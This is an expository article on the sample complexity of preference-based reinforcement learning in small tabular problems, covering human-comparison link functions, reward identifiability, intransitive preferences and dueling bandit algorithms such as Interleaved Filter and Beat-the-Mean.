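# How many human comparisons it takes to learn a good policy in small discrete problems

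## What is learned and what is counted

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. It usually receives a numerical reward after every decision. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two pieces of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, and the program has to work out good behaviour from these choices. This approach makes most sense where nobody can write down a reward that captures what they want. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives driving and robotics as examples, because users there have trouble both specifying a numerical reward and demonstrating the behaviour they want.

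The mathematical question is how many human comparisons are enough to learn a good policy, and how much the learner must also act in the environment. This question is clearest in small discrete problems, where a table can list every situation and every available action.

### A walk on a grid

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a four-by-four grid as one of the test problems in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. A walker starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right, moving only right or down. Three cells chosen at random hold a reward of 1/3 each, and the best route collects two of them. The learner never sees the rewards. It can only send the walker along two routes and get a judgment of which was better.

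Every route takes six moves, three to the right and three down, so there are 20 routes. If the answers were always correct, a knockout tournament would find the best route in 19 questions. This doesn't scale, though, because a ten-by-ten grid has only 100 cells but 48,620 routes. People also make mistakes. In the noisier of Xu and colleagues' two settings, a formula stands in for the person, and it picks the better of two routes only about 58% of the time when they differ by a single reward of 1/3. Being 95% sure which of those two routes is better, just by repeating the question, takes about 220 answers by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number, which is why most formulas in this subject contain 1/ε².

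The grid is a tabular Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Here S is 16, A is 2 and H is 6. At each step the learner sees the current state and picks an action. The environment then draws the next state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action (and, in the more general version, on the step number). Every move in the grid succeeds, whereas in a general process the walker may slip and land somewhere else.

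A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. On the grid, it is a route. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Nine of the grid's cells allow a choice between right and down, which gives 512 deterministic policies, but these produce only the 20 routes. A policy's value is the expected total reward of an episode played with it. The expectation matters when moves can slip, because one policy then produces many trajectories and the person making a comparison sees only one of them. An ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of the best possible.

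No number of comparisons can determine the rewards themselves. Every route on the grid crosses seven cells, so adding the same amount to every cell raises every total equally and changes no answer. The problem is still solvable because such a shift doesn't change the ranking of policies, but Xu and colleagues point out that it prevents the use of standard reward-based methods. Q-learning and value iteration, for instance, estimate how much reward will follow each action, and comparisons give no unbiased estimate of that amount.

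### Two goals and a bridge between them

One goal is to end up with a good policy. The learner fixes an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, experiments, and then must output a policy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It places no limit on how badly the learner behaves while experimenting.

The other goal is low regret, which does count the bad behaviour. Regret is the total value lost over all episodes played, compared with always using the best policy. Each preference question needs two trajectories, and Novoseller and colleagues count the shortfall of both. A learner that keeps comparing an excellent policy with a terrible one therefore adds the terrible policy's shortfall to its regret every time.

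Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes regret as an average-case measure that suits long-running systems where occasional mistakes are tolerable, and recommends PAC guarantees where mistakes are serious. One of his examples is a clinical trial, which cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes. The example also shows a limitation of PAC guarantees, which cover only the final treatment rule and don't limit the harm done during the trial.

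A regret bound converts into a PAC guarantee, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows in full. Suppose a learner's expected regret over T episodes is at most C√T, where C depends on the size of the problem but not on T. If we pick one of the T policies it played uniformly at random, that policy's expected shortfall equals the average expected regret per episode, which is at most C/√T. Setting this bound equal to ε shows that C²/ε² episodes are enough for an expected shortfall of at most ε.

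This controls the shortfall only on average, and a high-probability guarantee requires a somewhat larger count. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the shortfall exceeds C/(δ√T) is at most δ, so this argument gives a count of C²/(δ²ε²). Chen and colleagues let δ shrink no faster than one over a logarithm of the problem size, which keeps the extra factor logarithmic. For a very small δ, the 1/δ² factor is large, while an analysis aimed directly at the PAC goal usually adds only a factor of log(1/δ).

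Converting a bound on the episodes needed to find a good policy into a regret bound loses more than the reverse conversion. A learner that finds an ε-optimal policy after D/ε² episodes and then plays it forever may lose up to H in each exploratory episode (if each step's reward is at most 1) and up to ε in each later one, for a total of about DH/ε² + εT over T episodes. With the best choice of ε, this total grows like T to the power 2/3, which is worse than √T. Steier describes a stronger guarantee, due to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, that avoids this loss. It limits the number of episodes in which the policy is worse than ε-optimal, for every ε at once, and it implies a high-probability regret bound.

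Regret bounds can measure T in different units. The conversion above needs T in episodes, but Novoseller and colleagues measure T in environment steps, with two episodes per question.

### Answers and steps

If a learner asks for exactly one human comparison after every pair of episodes, a bound on the number of episodes also bounds the number of comparisons. But a learner can also run episodes without asking for a comparison, and often has to, so the two must then be counted separately.

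Suppose moves on the grid can slip, and the learner must determine whether right or down is better from a particular cell in the middle. It has to reach that cell twice, once for each action, before it can show a person two continuations to compare. If even the best policy for getting there succeeds only one time in ten, the learner needs about 20 walks, or 120 steps, for a single comparison. The person doesn't see the other 18 walks, so they take none of the person's time.

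Xu and colleagues therefore keep two separate counts. Comparison complexity is the number of pairwise human answers needed to reach a stated accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, and step complexity is the number of environment steps needed for the same goal. They separate the two because comparisons come from human workers and are often more expensive than further exploration. The two counts can trade off against each other. They prove two guarantees for nearly the same algorithm, one with fewer comparisons and the other with fewer steps. The two versions differ only in when the algorithm stops collecting comparisons for a state.

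Which count matters more depends on the application. Novoseller and colleagues observe that several earlier methods minimise questions because they assume that simulation between questions takes little effort. They are instead concerned with settings such as adaptive experiment design, or a robot working with people whose behaviour nobody can simulate well, where running an experiment takes as many resources as asking about it. A bound that guarantees few questions but allows a great many steps would be of little use there.

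Xu and colleagues list three kinds of comparison a person can make. In a trajectory comparison, the person sees two routes and names the more rewarding one. In an action comparison, the person says whether right or down is the better move from a given cell. In a state comparison, the person says which of two cells is better to be in.

Comparing actions or states is in one respect harder for a person than comparing trajectories, although it looks easier. To say that "right" is the better move, the person has to judge everything that is likely to follow, including how well the walker will play afterwards. To compare trajectories, they only have to judge what they have just watched. But the learner then receives only one bit about the sum of six rewards and has to work out which steps earned the preference, which is the credit assignment problem. Choosing which trajectories to compare sometimes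 helps. If two routes are identical except that one goes right and then down where the other goes down and then right, each visits one cell that the other doesn't, so the person's answer bears directly on those two cells.

Most of the theory uses trajectory comparisons. Xu and colleagues also allow comparisons of partial trajectories, which run from some step to the end of the episode. The middle-cell question above is a partial-trajectory comparison.

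### The benchmark when rewards are visible

To judge how much more data learning takes without a reward signal, we need to know how much it takes with one. For the tabular case, Chen and colleagues give the sharp rate as about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Steier gives the same rate and credits Zhang and colleagues with settling it. Since an episode has H steps, this is SAH⁴/ε² environment steps.

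The rate follows from a regret bound of √(SAH³T) by the conversion above, with C² = SAH³. Chen and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in the worst case. Their proof uses a process with a good state, where the learner earns 1 per step, and a bad state, where it earns nothing and can never leave. Every action in the good state carries a risk of about 1/H of falling into the bad one, and at each step one hidden action lowers that risk by an amount of order ε/H². A learner that misses the hidden action at every step loses about ε in total. Detecting a change of ε/H² in a probability of 1/H takes about (1/H) ÷ (ε/H²)² = H³/ε² tries for each action. Using S/2 independent copies of this process and starting each episode in a random one brings in the factor S.

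The formula SAH³/ε² describes how the number of episodes needed grows, but it is a poor forecast of the number for any particular small problem. For the grid with ε = 0.1, it gives 691,200 episodes, even though the grid has only 20 routes and no slipping. The figure is so high because the bound has to cover the worst process of that size, and the grid is much easier than that.

The benchmark is also easier for the learner because Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions. They consider this a modest simplification for ordinary numerical rewards. A preference-based learner, however, has to learn both the rewards and the transitions.

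This benchmark cannot be compared directly with published preference bounds, because researchers scale the total reward of an episode in two ways. Some let each step's reward range over [0,1], so the total can reach H. Others, including Xu and colleagues, require the best achievable value to lie in [0,1]. An error of 0.1 is a tenth of the whole range on the second scale but can be a tiny fraction of it on the first. Xu and colleagues quote H³SA/ε² as an upper bound for learning with visible rewards. The benchmark above has the same formula, but it counts episodes on the [0,H] scale, while theirs counts steps on the [0,1] scale. The meaning of S also differs. Xu and colleagues give each step a separate set of states and count all of them in S, while Chen and colleagues reuse the same S states at every step.

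### Before and after 2019

Preference-based methods had practical successes before they had many guarantees of the kind defined above. Novoseller and colleagues sort this earlier work by what the learner models. Wilson and colleagues (2012) kept a probability distribution over the policy's parameters and sampled from it to decide how to act, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013) also searched directly over policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) modelled which action is preferable in each state. Others, including Christiano and colleagues (2017) in their work on Atari games and simulated robots, inferred a reward or utility function from the answers and then optimised it.

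Theory was moving faster on a related problem, the dueling bandit, which already had a substantial set of proofs by then. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. This is in effect the one-state version of the problem here. With only one decision, the learner doesn't have to learn transitions or assign credit across a sequence of actions.

In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues published what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for the many-step problem. It is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how regret grows once the learner's estimates of rewards and transitions have converged. Xu and colleagues objected in 2020 that this convergence might take time exponential in H. Such a delay matters for a count because the conversion to C²/ε² episodes needs a bound that holds at a definite T. Xu and colleagues then gave what they describe as the first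 finite-time analysis, with explicit numbers of comparisons and steps for a given ε and δ. Both groups had to make an assumption about how a person's answers depend on the hidden reward. Novoseller and colleagues assumed a linear link function, which is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Xu and colleagues instead assumed a weaker condition on how often the better of two policies wins.

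## Choosing a model of how people compare

To infer the hidden reward from a person's answers, the learner must assume how the two are related. Most of the theory assumes that the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on x, the first trajectory's total reward minus the second's. The link function σ maps x to this probability. It equals 1/2 when the totals are equal, never decreases as x grows, and satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the order in which the person sees the trajectories doesn't matter.

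### Four link functions

The table below gives four common link functions. The last two columns show how often a person picks the better option when it is ahead by 1/3 (one reward on the grid) and by 2 (more than the grid allows).

| Link function | σ(x) | Setting | x = 1/3 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/2 + mx, for x between −1/(2m) and 1/(2m) | m = 1/4 | 58.3% | 100% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 1/(1 + e^(−x/c)) | c = 1 | 58.3% | 88.1% |
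| Thurstone | Φ(x/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve | s = 1 | 59.3% | 92.1% |
| Noiseless | 1 if x > 0, 1/2 if x = 0, 0 if x < 0 | none | 100% | 100% |

In both the logistic and Thurstone models, a person forms an impression of each option, equal to its true reward plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher impression. Independent normal errors with standard deviation s give the Thurstone model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, give the logistic model.

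The number c in the logistic formula is the temperature, and a higher temperature means more mistakes. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments at c = 1 and c = 0.001. At the lower temperature, a simulated person almost never makes a mistake when the difference is 1/3, so the logistic link is almost the same as the noiseless one. When differences are small compared with c, the logistic curve is close to a straight line of slope 1/(4c), which is why the first two rows of the table agree at a difference of 1/3.

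The linear link, which Novoseller and colleagues assumed, is convenient because the average answer minus 1/2 is proportional to the reward difference, so a learner can estimate rewards by linear regression. But a probability can't go above 1, and this limits the slope. If all we know about the six-step grid is that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the totals of two routes could differ by 6, so the slope can be at most 1/12. At that slope, a person picks the better of two routes that differ by 1/3 only 52.8% of the time. In an additional experiment, Xu and colleagues used a slope of 0.01, which lowers this to 50.3%.

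### What the answers can reveal

As the previous section showed, comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but the learner doesn't need it to rank policies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) suggest either fixing the constant by convention or using learned rewards only for comparing and ranking.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves comparisons unchanged only if the trajectories have equal length. If one route had five steps and another seven, adding 0.1 to each step's reward would shift the difference in total reward by 0.2 in favour of the longer route.

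On the grid, comparisons leave more than the constant undetermined. Every route crosses each of the seven diagonals once, so adding the same amount to every cell on a diagonal doesn't change any comparison. We can choose this amount separately for each diagonal, so route comparisons can determine only nine numbers from the 16 cell rewards. These are the differences in reward between neighbouring cells on the same diagonal, and they are enough to rank all 20 routes.

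Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what comparisons leave undetermined about the reward in general. Their main tool, potential shaping, assigns a number, the potential, to every state, then adds it to the reward when the learner enters the state and subtracts it when the learner leaves. These changes cancel along a trajectory, except at its two ends. (They work with endless trajectories and discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less and the cancellation includes the discount.) If a person compares full trajectories with logistic noise, even unlimited answers determine the reward of reachable transitions only up to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential. This ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment, because potential shaping never changes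 which policies are optimal.

Skalse and colleagues also considered a person who compares fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Even the additive constant can be determined, because the fragments can differ in length. Most of the tabular theory doesn't allow such comparisons.

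### Why mistakes are useful

Suppose a process has three final states: best, middle and worst. A person prefers best to middle 70% of the time and middle to worst 80% of the time. If the link is known to be logistic with temperature 1, the learner can calculate the gap x between two states from the preference probability p as x = ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 0.847 between best and middle and 1.386 between middle and worst, so the second gap is about 1.6 times the first.

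A person who never makes mistakes would always put the three states in the same order, so asking again would add no information and the learner would never find out which gap was larger. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that logistic comparisons leave less of the reward undetermined than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference. They also warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

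The sizes of the gaps matter when the learner has to choose between gambles. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), where RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, proves this with a small example in Lemma 3. Action a leads to the best or the worst state with equal probability, and action b always leads to the middle one. Action b is better if the best state is 0.5 above the middle and the worst is 1 below it, but a is better if the best is 1 above and the worst 0.5 below. The person's answers are noiseless and identical in both cases, so no number of them can show which action is better.

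The learner needs to know the link function as well as having noise in the comparisons (Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues). In the three-state example, if the person prefers best to worst 90.3% of the time, in addition to the 70% and 80% above, a logistic link with gaps of 0.847 and 1.386 fits all three figures. So does a bent line with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3, if its slope is 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and about half that afterwards. The logistic link places the middle state 62% of the way up from worst to best, while the bent line places it at 60%.

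Now let action a lead to the best state with probability 0.61 and to the worst otherwise, while b again leads to the middle state. On the scale from worst to best, a is worth 61%. So b is better under the logistic link and a is better under the bent line. (The printed proof has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which makes b better under both links. With the probabilities given here, the lemma holds.)

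A wrong choice in this example loses only about 1% of the distance between the best and worst states, but the loss can be much larger if the learner knows only that the link is increasing. The learner can then infer from the 70% and 80% only that the lower gap is larger, so the middle state could be anywhere between halfway up and the top.

### The slope constant

Wang and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that the link is known and that its slope is at least some α > 0 for every reward difference between −H and H. The slope constant is the largest such α, which is the link's smallest slope over this range. Some papers use κ = 1/α instead.

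The slope constant α determines how much errors can grow when the learner converts answers into rewards. If its estimate of a preference probability is off by e, its estimate of the reward difference can be off by as much as e/α. This is why 1/α² appears in many counts of comparisons.

For the linear link, α is m. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so its slope constant depends on how large the differences can be. At temperature 1, α is 0.224 if totals differ by at most 2/3, as on the grid, but only 0.0025 if the learner must allow for differences of up to 6. Lowering the temperature makes the middle steeper but the ends much flatter. At c = 0.001, α is less than 10⁻²⁸⁰ even with differences of at most 2/3. The noiseless link is flat except for its jump at zero, so it has no positive slope constant.

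### When the better policy loses

So far, each comparison has been between two fixed outcomes. But the learner has to choose a policy, and a policy may produce a different trajectory each time. Xu and colleagues show how much this matters with two policies. Policy 1 earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its value is 0.1. Policy 2 always earns 0.01, so its value is only 0.01. But a person who compares one trajectory from each and makes no mistakes prefers the one from policy 1 only when it earns 1, which is 10% of the time.

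With a logistic link, policy 1 wins with probability

0.1 × σ(0.99) + 0.9 × σ(−0.01).

At temperature 0.1, policy 1 wins 52.8% of comparisons. The person almost never misses the large difference of 0.99, but is close to guessing when the difference is 0.01, picking policy 1's zero 47.5% of the time. Policy 1's rare large win therefore outweighs its many tiny losses. At temperature 0.01, the person notices the small difference much more often and picks the zero only 27% of the time, so policy 1 wins 34.2% of comparisons. Its win rate crosses 50% at a temperature of about 0.045. Under the Thurstone link, it crosses 50% when the error in each impression has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

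With a linear link of slope m, policy 1 wins with probability 1/2 + 0.09m, where 0.09 is the difference between the two policies' values. This is above one half for every positive slope, so changing the slope never changes which policy wins more often.

The person in this example follows the logistic model exactly at every temperature, so they are more likely to prefer the higher-reward trajectory in any pair. Yet at c = 0.01 they pick the worse policy about two times in three, so an assumption about how people compare trajectories doesn't automatically hold for how they compare policies.

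With three policies, the winners can form a circle. That is Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues. Their example has a single real decision, with three actions:

- Policy X earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.01, for a value of 0.208.
- Policy Y always earns 0.02.
- Policy Z earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for a value of 0.3.

In noiseless comparisons, Y beats X 80% of the time, because X usually earns only 0.01. Z beats Y 60% of the time. X beats Z 52% of the time, because Z wins only when it earns 0.5 and X earns 0.01, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. No policy beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other option more than half the time). There is still a von Neumann winner, which is a randomised choice that no alternative beats on average.

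Moderate noise breaks the circle. The table compares noiseless answers with logistic answers at temperature 0.1, and lists the higher-value policy first in each pair.

| Pair | Difference in value | Wins for the first, noiseless | Wins for the first, logistic with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z against X | 0.092 | 48% | 62.9% |
| X against Y | 0.188 | 20% | 58.0% |
| Z against Y | 0.280 | 60% | 77.5% |

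At this temperature, the policy with the higher value wins every pairing, and Z is the Condorcet winner.

### Assumptions about policies

Xu and colleagues conclude from the circle that assumptions about trajectory preferences cannot guarantee a unique solution. They therefore make an assumption about policies directly. Write φ for the margin, which is the probability that the first policy wins minus 1/2. Their Assumption 1 is that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever policy π₁ has a higher value than π₂ from some state s,

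φ(π₁, π₂) ≥ C₀ × (value of π₁ from s − value of π₂ from s),

where the person compares a random trajectory from each policy, both starting at s. The policy with the highest value is then also the Condorcet winner, and a learner can choose between policies simply by counting wins. In the two-policy example, the values differ by 0.09. At c = 0.1, the margin is 0.0275, so the assumption holds for any C₀ up to about 0.31. At c = 0.01, the margin is negative and no positive C₀ will do.

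They also define two conditions on triples of policies that some dueling bandit algorithms require. Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be in decreasing order of value.

- Strong stochastic transitivity means that φ(π₁, π₃) is at least as large as both φ(π₁, π₂) and φ(π₂, π₃). The margin between the top and bottom policies is at least as large as either of the margins in between.
- The stochastic triangle inequality means that φ(π₁, π₃) is at most φ(π₁, π₂) + φ(π₂, π₃). The top policy's margin over the bottom one cannot exceed the sum of the two steps.

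The logistic column of the table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because the margin of Z over Y is 0.275 and the two steps add up to only 0.129 + 0.080 = 0.209. For these three policies, a learner could safely use an algorithm that needs only strong stochastic transitivity, but an algorithm that also needs the triangle inequality would come with no guarantee.

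In Proposition 2, Xu and colleagues give two cases in which an assumption about trajectories does imply all three conditions on policies. One is the linear link, where the margin between two trajectories is m times their difference in reward. The average margin over random trajectories is then m times the difference in value, so Assumption 1 holds with C₀ = m. This is how their assumption generalises the one Novoseller and colleagues made.

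The other case has deterministic transitions and a constant margin, meaning that the more rewarding trajectory wins with the same probability, above one half, however small the difference in reward. Each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory, so comparing two policies is the same as comparing their trajectories. More generally, if transitions and policies are both deterministic, any link with a positive slope constant satisfies Assumption 1 with C₀ = α. The grid without slipping is therefore a safe test problem for any of the noisy links in the first table.

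When moves can slip, neither case covers the logistic link. Xu and colleagues remark that Assumption 1 holds under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, but this is true only if those models are applied to policies, with the difference in value as the input. A person who compares trajectories according to the logistic model can violate the assumption, as the two-policy example shows. One of the paper's experiments uses random transitions and logistic comparisons of trajectories at c = 0.001. The paper's algorithm beat both baselines there, but Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that Assumption 1 holds in that setting.

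Their conclusion that trajectory assumptions cannot give a unique solution is also stronger than the example supports, since the linear link is itself an assumption about trajectories. Wang and colleagues define the best policy by its expected reward, so by their definition Z is the best of the three even when the wins form a circle. The circle only makes counting wins an unreliable way to find the best policy, and a learner that knows the link can instead convert the answers into rewards and calculate each policy's value.

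In the two-policy example at c = 0.01, this approach avoids the wrong choice but needs many answers. The learner can easily measure the gap of 0.01 between the rewards 0 and 0.01. To conclude that policy 1 is better, it must also establish that the large reward exceeds 0.01 by more than 0.09. With a gap of exactly 0.09, the large reward would already win 99.988% of comparisons, so the learner needs about 24,000 unanimous answers to be 95% sure that the gap is larger.

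### Whether people answer this way

Three options are enough to test the logistic model, which predicts that odds multiply. If the first option beats the second at odds of 7 to 3 and the second beats the third at odds of 4 to 1, the first must beat the third at odds of 28 to 3, which is the 90.3% in Lemma 2. Any model with an increasing link and a single fixed reward makes the weaker prediction that preferences never form a cycle.

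People don't always meet even the weaker condition. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, attributes this to people judging different pairs by different criteria. Someone choosing a flat might prefer the first to the second for its price and the second to the third for its size, yet prefer the third to the first.

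*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset for training reward models, also says that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context. Its developers look for cycles in the answers, and correct or down-weight answers that conflict with a trusted reward model. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which they describe as a smooth approximation. The cleaning may well produce a better reward model, but a good fit to the cleaned data would be weak evidence that the original answers followed the logistic curve.

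*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) contains a more direct test, though of language models' choices rather than people's. In every combination of model and dataset, the choices were significantly more intransitive than random noise around a single ranking could explain. The test relies on the claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That claim is too broad, since policies X, Y and Z have random utilities and the preferences among them form a circle. Strong stochastic transitivity does hold when every option gets independent noise from the same distribution, as in the logistic and Thurstone models.

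Disagreement between people can also break the logistic model, even if every individual follows it. Suppose half the respondents are careful, with gaps of 3 between the first and second options and between the second and third, at temperature 1. The other half pick at random. Together, they prefer the first to the second 72.6% of the time, and the second to the third equally often. From these rates, the logistic model predicts that they will prefer the first to the third 87.6% of the time, but the actual rate is 74.9%. The model still gets the order of the three options right here, but it gets the sizes of the gaps wrong.

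*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling answers from different people doesn't recover a neutral human preference. The fitted score depends partly on how the designers sampled the comparisons and which loss function they used. Collecting more pairwise answers may not help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers cannot identify the different types of respondent, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more options.

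This evidence is mostly about circles and disagreement, and much less about the exact shape of the curve for a single consistent person. Statisticians can test that shape. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) constructs a test of whether a set of comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model. With n options and k answers for every pair, the smallest departure such a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so detecting a departure half as large takes four times as many answers per pair.

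Telling the logistic curve from the Thurstone curve is especially hard. From answers of 70% and 80% to the first two comparisons, the logistic model predicts 90.3% for the third and the Thurstone model predicts 91.4%. Even if the 70% and 80% were exact, that gap would reach two standard errors only after almost 3,000 answers to the third comparison. The choice between the two curves also matters little for the decision in Lemma 2. The logistic model places the middle state 62.1% of the way up and the Thurstone model places it 61.6% of the way up, so they lead to different actions only if the gamble's chance of success lies between those two figures.

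## Finding the best action when there is one decision

When H = 1, the problem is a dueling bandit, and a policy is a choice among K actions. Each question uses two environment steps, so the number of answers also determines the number of steps.

Most of the theory for a single decision works with win rates and doesn't recover rewards. As before, the margin of one action over another is its win rate minus 1/2. An action is ε-optimal in margins if no other action beats it by a margin above ε. If finding such an action takes K/ε² comparisons and the slope constant is α, then finding an action whose reward is within ε of the best takes K/(α²ε²).

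### The price of a close comparison

Suppose a learner has to find out whether one action beats another with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed win rate after n independent comparisons is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The same bound applies to the chance that it is too low by t or more.

The learner can draw a line halfway between the two possibilities, at 1/2 + ε/2. Either mistake then needs a deviation of at least ε/2, which has probability at most e^(−nε²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

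n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε².

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 600 answers. If the learner only has to identify the better action, and the margin is at least ε in either direction, the two possibilities are twice as far apart, so 150 answers are enough.

No test can avoid the 1/ε² factor. The number of wins in n answers has a standard deviation of about √n/2, while the expected number of wins differs by nε between the two possibilities. This difference is smaller than one standard deviation until n reaches about 1/(4ε²), so with fewer answers both possibilities often produce the same results.

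A learner rarely knows the margin beforehand, but it can keep collecting comparisons until the better action is clear. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) put an interval of half-width √(ln(1/δ)/t) around the observed win rate after t comparisons, and stop once the interval excludes 1/2. This takes about ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons when the margin is Δ, so larger margins need fewer.

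Checking after every answer makes the learner more likely to be misled by chance at some point. The printed proof treats each check separately, but the interval is wide enough to cover them all. Each check is misleading with probability at most 2δ². The paper sets δ = 1/(TK²), where T is the total number of comparisons, so the probability that any check in a match is misleading is at most 2/(TK⁴), which is less than δ.

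### Interleaved Filter on four actions

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, assumes that the actions have a strict order from best to worst, and that margins satisfy both strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. It needs to know T in advance but not ε. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random action as the candidate and compare it with each remaining action in turn.
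2. Drop any action that the candidate confidently beats.
3. When some action confidently beats the candidate, make it the new candidate. Drop the old one, along with every action that was trailing it at that moment, even if only slightly.
4. Discard the old counts and repeat until one action is left. Compare that action with itself for the rest of the T rounds.

Transitivity justifies dropping the trailing actions. If a trailing action were better than the new candidate, it would beat the old candidate at least as often as the new one does, so it would be unlikely to be trailing when the new candidate is far ahead.

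The table below gives win rates for four actions, with the row action against the column action. They satisfy all three assumptions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| C | 32% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| D | 25% | 32% | 40% | 50% |

Let T be 10,000, so that ln(1/δ) is 11.98, and suppose that every observed win rate equals the true one. The first candidate happens to be C. A leads C by 0.18 and is confidently ahead after 11.98/0.18², or 370, comparisons. B leads C by only 0.10, which isn't conclusive yet, so B stays in. D trails C and drops out. The three matches have used 1,110 comparisons so far.

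A is now the candidate and B is its only rival. A leads by 0.10, so this match takes 1,199 comparisons, which brings the total to 2,309. If the algorithm had kept D, A would have needed another 192 comparisons to eliminate it.

Regret in this literature usually means the average margin by which the best action beats the two chosen actions. By that measure, the run's total regret is about 225, and the remaining 7,691 rounds, which compare A with itself, add none.

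In general, let Δ be the best action's smallest margin over any other. A match takes on the order of log T/Δ² comparisons at most. When the candidate is only Δ worse than the best action, each comparison costs about Δ, so the match costs about log T/Δ. (The triangle inequality is needed because the candidate's opponent may be much worse than the candidate, and regret counts both.)

The number of matches depends on how quickly good candidates appear. In the worst case, each new candidate is equally likely to be any of the actions better than the previous one, which gives about ln K candidates and K ln K matches. Dropping the actions that are trailing when a round ends reduces this to order K matches, because a bad action has at least an even chance of being among them. The expected regret is therefore of order K log T/Δ.

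Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They take a problem in which action 1 is best and every margin is Δ, then change it so that some other action j beats every other action by Δ. Only comparisons involving j can distinguish the two problems, and each provides information of order Δ². An algorithm with low regret in both must therefore compare j about log T/Δ² times even when action 1 is best. Each of those comparisons adds at least Δ/2 to the averaged regret, and the same argument applies to each of the K − 1 choices of j.

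An algorithm that uses few comparisons can still have high regret. Suppose two actions lose to the best one almost every time, but one beats the other 51% of the time. Finding the better of the two with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 comparisons, each of which adds almost 0.5 to the regret. A tournament that settles every match would incur all of this regret, whereas Interleaved Filter can drop both actions as soon as it has a good candidate.

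### When transitivity holds only roughly

Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, measured win rates among six methods of ranking search results in an archive of scientific papers. Method A beat B 55% of the time and B beat D 56% of the time, but A beat D only 54% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat D at least 56% of the time.

They therefore assume only that, when a third action ranks between the best action and a worse one, γ times the best action's margin over the worse one is at least as large as both the best action's margin over the third and the third's margin over the worse one. Strong stochastic transitivity is the case γ = 1, and the search data require γ = 1.5. They keep the triangle inequality, but both conditions now apply only to triples that include the best action.

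They also say the data satisfy the triangle inequality, but the printed figures violate it. A's margin over F is 0.11, which is more than the sum of A's margin over D (0.04) and D's margin over F (0.00). Rounding is too small to explain this, though sampling error might. Their results extend to a looser inequality that multiplies the sum of the two smaller margins by a constant, which would have to be at least 2.75 here.

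Beat-the-Mean scores each action by its win rate against opponents drawn at random from the remaining actions, rather than against a single candidate for the best action. It always tests the action with the fewest recorded comparisons next. When the lowest score is clearly below the highest, it removes the lowest-scoring action and deletes every comparison against it from the other actions' records.

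With high probability, its regret is of order γ⁷K log T/Δ. At γ = 1.5, the factor γ⁷ is about 17. Yue and Joachims suspect that a loose step in their proof causes most of this factor, but they don't know whether a better bound is possible in the worst case.

In simulations with γ = 1, the average regret of both algorithms grew linearly with the number of actions, although Interleaved Filter's varied far more from run to run. With 500 actions, Interleaved Filter's regret began to grow faster than linearly when γ reached about 1.3. In these simulations, every action except the best lost most clearly to the action ranked just above it. The action most likely to replace a candidate was therefore only one place better, so with K actions, Interleaved Filter could go through about K candidates and K² matches.

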